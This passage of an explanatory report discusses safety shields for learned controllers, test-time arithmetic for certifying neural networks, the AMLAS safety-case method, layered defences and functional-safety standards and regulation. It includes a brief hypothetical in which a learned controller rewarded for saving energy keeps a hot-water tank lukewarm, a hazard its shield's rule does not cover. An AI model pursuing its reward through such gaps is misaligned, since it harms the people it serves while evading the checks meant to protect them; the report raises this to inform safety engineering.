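A shield that allows for more possible states has to intervene more often, and unnecessary interventions create pressure to weaken it, as false alarms did with ATG's car in Tempe. The number of unnecessary interventions depends largely on whether the allowance varies with the actual uncertainty. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) observes that perception errors often vary with the state. If a detector can be 8 m wrong at 100 m but half a metre wrong at 10 m, a fixed allowance of 8 m would keep a car from ever parking.

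Paudel and Borquez (2026) measured the difference in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*. Their filter treats an obstacle as larger when the position estimate is less certain, and calculates how the uncertainty will change as the machine moves. In one simulation, a car finds its position from a beacon and has to steer around an obstacle while driving away from the beacon, so its readings get steadily worse. They ran each filter 2,000 times.

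| Filter | Collisions | Share of time it intervened | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an exact position | 61.3% | 19% | 0.04 m |
| Fixed margin for the uncertainty expected at the obstacle | 0.15% | 29% | 0.53 m |
| Fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 0% | 49% | 1.14 m |
| Margin that follows the uncertainty | 0% | 29% | 0.70 m |

The filter that assumes an exact position adds little protection compared with having no filter, when the car collided in 93.4 per cent of runs. A well-chosen fixed margin does nearly as well as the adjustable one, with three collisions in 2,000 runs, but choosing it requires knowing in advance how uncertain the position will be at the obstacle.

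A more cautious filter can make smaller corrections overall. In a second simulation, a small drone flew past an obstacle in the worst possible wind. The filter that assumed an exact position collided in 70.8 per cent of runs. The filter that tracked the uncertainty in position had no collisions at its stricter setting, and it changed the drone's commands by about 16 per cent less in total, because it started earlier and could correct gently. In a third simulation, a pursuer tried to hit the vehicle and the sensors were deliberately poor. Tracking the uncertainty reduced collisions from between 24 and 30 per cent to between 0.1 and 2.5 per cent, but the filter intervened in 91 to 100 per cent of runs, compared with about 20 per cent for the filter that assumed an exact position.

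The guarantee behind these results applies to a single instant. If the filter enlarges the obstacle by κ standard deviations of the position error, the probability that the machine is outside the real obstacle at that instant is at least

1 − e^(−κ²/2)

for a position in two dimensions. This is 86.5 per cent for κ = 2 and 98.9 per cent for κ = 3. Paudel and Borquez do not prove a limit for the whole run. They also assume that the errors follow a bell curve whose width the filter has right. That is reasonable for a radio beacon, but Scarbro and Mangal warn that a neural network's errors need not follow any such simple curve. A detector that is 8 m wrong and reports an uncertainty of half a metre would defeat this filter as easily as the plain one.

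Poor measurements are not the only reason a filter refuses safe actions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter given the full state as input still refused 60 per cent of safe actions at the strictest setting in the comparison and 5 per cent at the most lenient. The same kind of filter working from a learned summary of the scene refused 28 and 4.4 per cent at the same settings, so a better choice of input can allow many more safe actions at the same accepted level of hazard.

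Planning ahead can also reduce how much a filter has to correct. A standard filter makes each correction as small as possible without considering the next one. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a network that estimates how much later correction each action will require. Across 100 collision-avoidance tests, this halved the average correction effort. This is a sensible use of a learned component because the network only helps to choose among actions that already meet the safety condition, so its mistakes can make the ride less smooth but not less safe.

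### Hazards missing from the rule

Suppose the hot-water tank's level sensor is exact, the model of its valve is right and the shield is fast enough, so every condition holds and the tank never overflows or runs dry. If the learned controller also sets the temperature and is rewarded for saving energy, it may keep the water lukewarm, which allows the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease to grow. The shield does not intervene, because its rule covers only the water level and valve wear.

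Leaving temperature out was reasonable when the controller could not change it. But designers must decide what is irrelevant to safety before they know what the learned controller will do. Zheng and colleagues say the field's open questions include how to write the right rule and how to make sure a simplified model keeps what matters.

A shield can also cause an accident if its rule omits a hazard. The braking car's rule covers only the obstacle ahead. If a lorry is following 10 m behind, braking at 8 m/s² satisfies the rule but may still kill someone. Engineers can add the lorry to the rule, but then the shield needs a rear sensor with a known error and a model of how lorries brake. Even then, in some situations no action will satisfy both parts of the rule.

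Zheng and colleagues suggest that language models could propose requirements and point out missing assumptions, with separate checks on each proposal. Such checks can establish that a new rule is consistent with the others and that the machine can obey it, but not that the list of rules is complete. A missing rule won't show up in the shield's log either, because a hazard outside the rules never causes a trip. The owner of the hot-water tank would discover the hazard only if the tank had a thermometer.

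## Whether a learned component may carry a safety function

The owner of the hot-water tank can add a thermometer and a cut-off switch, neither of which needs a learned component. No equally simple instrument recognises pedestrians, so a car's designers have to decide whether a neural network may be part of the safety function.

Some engineers would keep learned components out of safety functions. Others would allow them if developers supplied enough evidence about the data, the performance and the operating conditions. A third group would allow them only in systems that stay safe when the learned component is wrong. Much of the disagreement is about what testing can prove.

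### How long a failure-free test must be

If a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of getting through t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ need a test so long that a component with exactly that rate would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, which gives t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

The 3/n rule for the insulin trials is the same calculation in reverse. For a safety function that has to act often or continuously, it gives these test times:

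| Target | Highest failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours | With one machine | With 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Level 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| Level 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Level 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| Critical aircraft systems | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

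The last row concerns failures that would bring down an airliner. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that all the aircraft of one type may make up to a billion flights between them, and that such failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in all those flights. Their simpler rule for test time is that after n hours without a failure, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50–50. A billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years, would therefore give only an even chance of getting through the next billion without a failure.

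A fleet on the road collects experience faster than a laboratory. Cars in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so robotaxis would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's recall over hand signals, would take about 22 months at 100 miles a day each. Demonstrating a tenfold improvement would take 18 years, and retraining the network may restart the count. Even a tenfold improvement might not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who thought that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although the country now has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year.

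Engineers count demands instead of hours for a guard that seldom acts. By the same rule, 30 demands without a failure support level 1, 300 support level 2, and 30,000 support level 4. A manufacturer could stage 300 demands in a few weeks, so testing can in principle support the lower levels. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that even one failure in a thousand is hard to establish, because the tests have to be a random sample of what the guard will meet in service, and someone has to judge every result correctly. Three hundred crossings by the same dummy in daylight would not be a random sample.

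### Keeping learned components out

Testing alone could not have certified an airliner's control software either. Its makers also examine the design, which greatly reduces the testing they need. Suppose this examination makes them 95 per cent confident that a program contains no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours of testing then support about 10n hours of service instead of n. If the first aircraft of a type will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin service, and the first year's experience helps to support the second.

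Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can examine a neural network in this way, because its developers find its weights by experiment. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this well short of the understanding a safety argument needs. Without that understanding, the network gets no tenfold credit and only its test hours count.

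This argument is strong for large networks and strict targets, but it does not cover every learned component. Suppose a small network estimates the temperature of a brake from two readings, each a whole number from 0 to 255. It has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs. If engineers know the right answer for each, a computer can check them all almost instantly, and the network's behavior is then as fully known as the contents of a printed table. A network that takes a million-pixel camera image has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

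Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put a conventional guard around a learned component that engineers cannot check. If a drone is safe as long as it stays within a certain airspace, an ordinary navigation system can detect that it is leaving, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Sometimes designers can change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

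On a public road, however, a learned component may be the only one that can recognise a pedestrian early enough. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard without learned perception tends to detect hazards late and respond abruptly, and that braking for obstacles ahead addresses only some kinds of crash. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing automatic brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions.

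Leaving the network out could therefore lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose cars of one model get into 1,000 situations a year in which they will hit a pedestrian unless something intervenes. A learned emergency brake that fails one time in ten would prevent 900 of those collisions, even though it could never qualify for a strict safety level.

But a manufacturer can fit such a brake without relying on it in the safety argument. A manufacturer that does rely on the brake may use it to justify driving at 45 mph past a row of parked cars. Otherwise, it has to make the car safe enough by other means, such as driving more slowly. If there are no other means, anyone who accepts the case for exclusion has to conclude that the car should not drive there.

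### Guidance for industrial plants

Excluding learned components is much less of a loss in a plant where floats, pressure gauges and limit switches already detect the main hazards. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) largely favours excluding them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as dams and production lines.

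The agencies warn that AI can invent plausible but false information. They conclude that "AI such as LLMs" (large language models) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

The phrase "such as" leaves unclear which other kinds of AI the agencies meant. Elsewhere in the document, they describe small pre-trained models that already run in some plant controllers, and they list maintaining a known safe state among those models' tasks without objection. The guidance is also voluntary.

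CISA and its partners advise plants to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, though they add that problems can escalate before operators notice. They also recommend that plants set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation, and that staff learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what they can see and hear.

### Admitting them with structured evidence

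*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for developing a safety case. A safety case is an explicit argument that a component is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The paper's worked example is a network that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

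1. Scope: Engineers decide what the car needs from the component, whatever its technology. Here it must detect a stop sign within 80 m in 95 per cent of frames. It may report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and it must place signs within 1.2 m of their true position.
2. Requirements: They translate these needs into quantities that developers can measure. The example uses a combined score for detection and location, which must be at least 0.90 across a list of conditions.
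3. Data: The images have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, they come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that British roads don't have. Too few images show heavy rain, so they add artificial ones.
4. Training: The developers record why they chose this type of network and these settings, and test the candidates on images they have set aside.
5. Verification: Testers who are independent of the developers try the chosen network on new images, including deliberately hard ones, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. Where they can, they also prove mathematically that small changes to an image do not change the answer.
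6. Deployment: Engineers check that the component still meets its requirements inside the car.

The method makes three assumptions, each of which can fail: that developers can turn the car's needs into measurable requirements, that data can replace a written specification, and that tests on well-chosen data predict performance in service.

A network can meet the requirement to detect signs in 95 per cent of frames and still miss some signs entirely. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a camera that takes 20 frames a second records 80 frames in the last 80 m. If misses are spread evenly, the network misses each sign in about four of those frames, and the car still stops. But a network that always detects 19 signs out of 20, and never detects the twentieth because ivy covers its edge, also succeeds in 95 per cent of frames overall. Paterson and colleagues rightly start from the number of missed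 signs that would be acceptable in 1,000 miles. To stay within that number, developers need a limit on missed frames for each sign as well as on the average across all frames.

The combined score raises a similar problem, because accurate detection can offset poor localisation. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask developers to show that a network that passes on the combined score also meets the separate requirements for misses, false detections and distance.

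The list of conditions in the example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some may be impossible. Testing 300 different signs under each combination would take more than half a million tests. The list also leaves out snow, and testing in rain and fog can't establish how the network performs when snow is sticking to the sign, no matter how many tests are run.

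Statistical evidence holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Paterson and colleagues accept that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems, and that mathematical proofs do not yet scale to networks as large as those in many industrial applications. A manufacturer can respond by forbidding a car to drive in snow, for example, but then something has to detect snow reliably, and that detector needs a safety argument too.

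AMLAS is still valuable because a written argument gives a regulator something specific to challenge. Anyone who reads the list of conditions can see that snow is missing and ask about it, which they couldn't do from an accuracy score alone. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome careful training and testing as good practice but deny that it amounts to assurance for high-risk uses. They complain that such work often lacks a realistic assessment of how much harm a failure could do and how much confidence is therefore needed.

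### Admitting them in a system that tolerates their errors

A learned component can also contribute to safety in a system that does not depend on it alone. Bloomfield and Rushby take nuclear power stations as their model. An operating system runs the reactor efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if the reactor leaves a safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the limitation system fails. Engineers prove the strict safety claim for the shutdown system alone. The limitation system makes expensive, disruptive shutdowns rare.

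In a car, the first two layers could use learned components and the third could be a simple emergency brake. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake, which cannot identify the object, would stop the car abruptly once the car came close. A learned safety layer that treats every unidentified object as an obstacle could change lanes earlier, so the brake would not have to act.

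Suppose the main system gets into a dangerous situation once every 100 hours, and the emergency brake fails in one of every 1,000 such situations. Without a layer between them, the car has an accident every 100,000 hours on average. If a learned safety layer resolves 99 per cent of the situations before the brake is needed, the average rises to 10 million hours, and if it resolves 90 per cent, to 1 million.

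These improvements disappear if the learned layer fails in every situation where the brake also fails. The car is then back to an accident every 100,000 hours. But accidents cannot become more frequent than that as long as the learned layer creates no new dangers. A manufacturer can therefore base the safety claim on the brake and treat any further reduction in accidents as a bonus.

Fraunhofer IKS follows the same principle with its safety envelope for Hitachi's robot arm. Most factory robots have fixed programs and cannot adjust when material quality varies, which can lead to uneven products and downtime. A learned planner might solve this, so manufacturers have a reason to accept the extra work of building safeguards around it.

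The approach fails if every safeguard relies on the same learned perception. If a network misses a pedestrian, a guard that checks the car's planned path against the network's list of objects will treat the path as clear. Like a shield, the guard depends on an accurate measurement of the state. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that neither the guard nor the whole system is then assured, even if engineers have proved the guard's software correct.

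One remedy they consider is to give the guard its own sensors and a simpler task, such as detecting objects without identifying them and leaving a wide space around each. But if the guard's perception also relies on a network, they regard the assurance as weak, because nobody can show that the two networks fail independently.

Another option is a set of simple guards, each for a narrow range of conditions. In dense traffic, a radar could trigger emergency braking. On a highway, cameras with conventional software could look farther ahead and reduce the speed. Another component has to recognise the conditions and select the right guard, but this is easier than understanding the whole scene.

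Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a perception system that continually predicts what its sensors should detect next. If a car it has been following suddenly vanishes from the image, the system treats this as a surprise and looks for an explanation, such as a white lorry that blocks the view and blends into the clouds. The system can then slow down or change lanes before it has identified the lorry. They consider this design promising but expect it to support only modest confidence.

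The need for shared perception is a serious objection, but it applies more to some hazards than to others. A guard that measures only position and speed could have predicted the Tempe collision, but to protect a child standing still on a kerb, it would have to slow the car near every child-sized object.

### What the functional-safety standards allow

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before neural networks were common in machines. Its methods for preventing software faults are hard to apply to a trained network. One of its tables advises against "artificial intelligence" for fault correction at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. That entry concerns programs that diagnose and correct faults while a system is running, so it is not a general ban on learned components.

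ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), deals with learned components more directly. It describes risks and methods for using AI inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The design use is probably the easiest to justify, because if a language model drafts the program for the tank's interlock, the result is ordinary code that engineers can read and test. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

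It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology requires additional methods, which are already known. For class III, nobody has identified sufficient methods. The brake network with 65,536 inputs might well belong in class I. A pedestrian detector belongs in class II if one accepts methods such as AMLAS as sufficient, and in class III if one does not, so the classification does not settle the disagreement over those methods.

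The third edition of IEC 61508 is likely to use these classes. A 2025 draft scope published by the British standards body BSI applies part 1 to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not extend part 1 to class III software, although it allows safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs such software. According to the summary of the final version, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the requirements accompanying its new text on AI, human factors and security cover only hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance.

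Voting on part 1 and on part 3, which covers software, closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC has not yet published either. According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the new edition should be available in early 2027.

TS 22440 is further behind. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body, describes part 1 as requirements for the three uses in TR 5469. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. If IEC keeps the wording of its 2025 draft and publishes before TS 22440 is published, manufacturers with class II networks will have to meet requirements that are not yet final.

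Cars have a separate document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. Its approach resembles AMLAS. Developers set safety requirements for the learned component, justify their data, write a safety argument and keep monitoring the component in service. PAS 8800 does not set a single acceptable error rate for all networks, so each manufacturer has to justify its own.

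Bloomfield and Rushby report that critics of ISO 21448 object to developers supporting their claims with experiments that are often massive but still incomplete. The same objection applies to PAS 8800. The critics also want mathematical methods, which can in principle examine every case within a defined setting. Paterson and colleagues argue that established safety methods for ordinary software don't suit machine learning, where developers collect data and train a model instead of writing a detailed specification. CISA and its partners object that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing, so they offer little help to a plant.

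### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 will require an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and of machines with such systems built in to perform safety functions. Manufacturers can assess many other safety components themselves, but for these they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved.

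The regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

"Self-evolving" most naturally describes a component that keeps learning in service. This is a poor test of whether a component needs outside assessment, because a network with fixed weights can still be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. A manufacturer might nevertheless use it to argue that such a network needs no assessment.

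The regulation does not specify how much testing a learned guard needs or what error rate is acceptable. Unless TS 22440 is published soon, a notified body that receives such a guard in early 2027 will have to rely largely on TR 5469, which sets no requirements, and on the manufacturer's own safety case.
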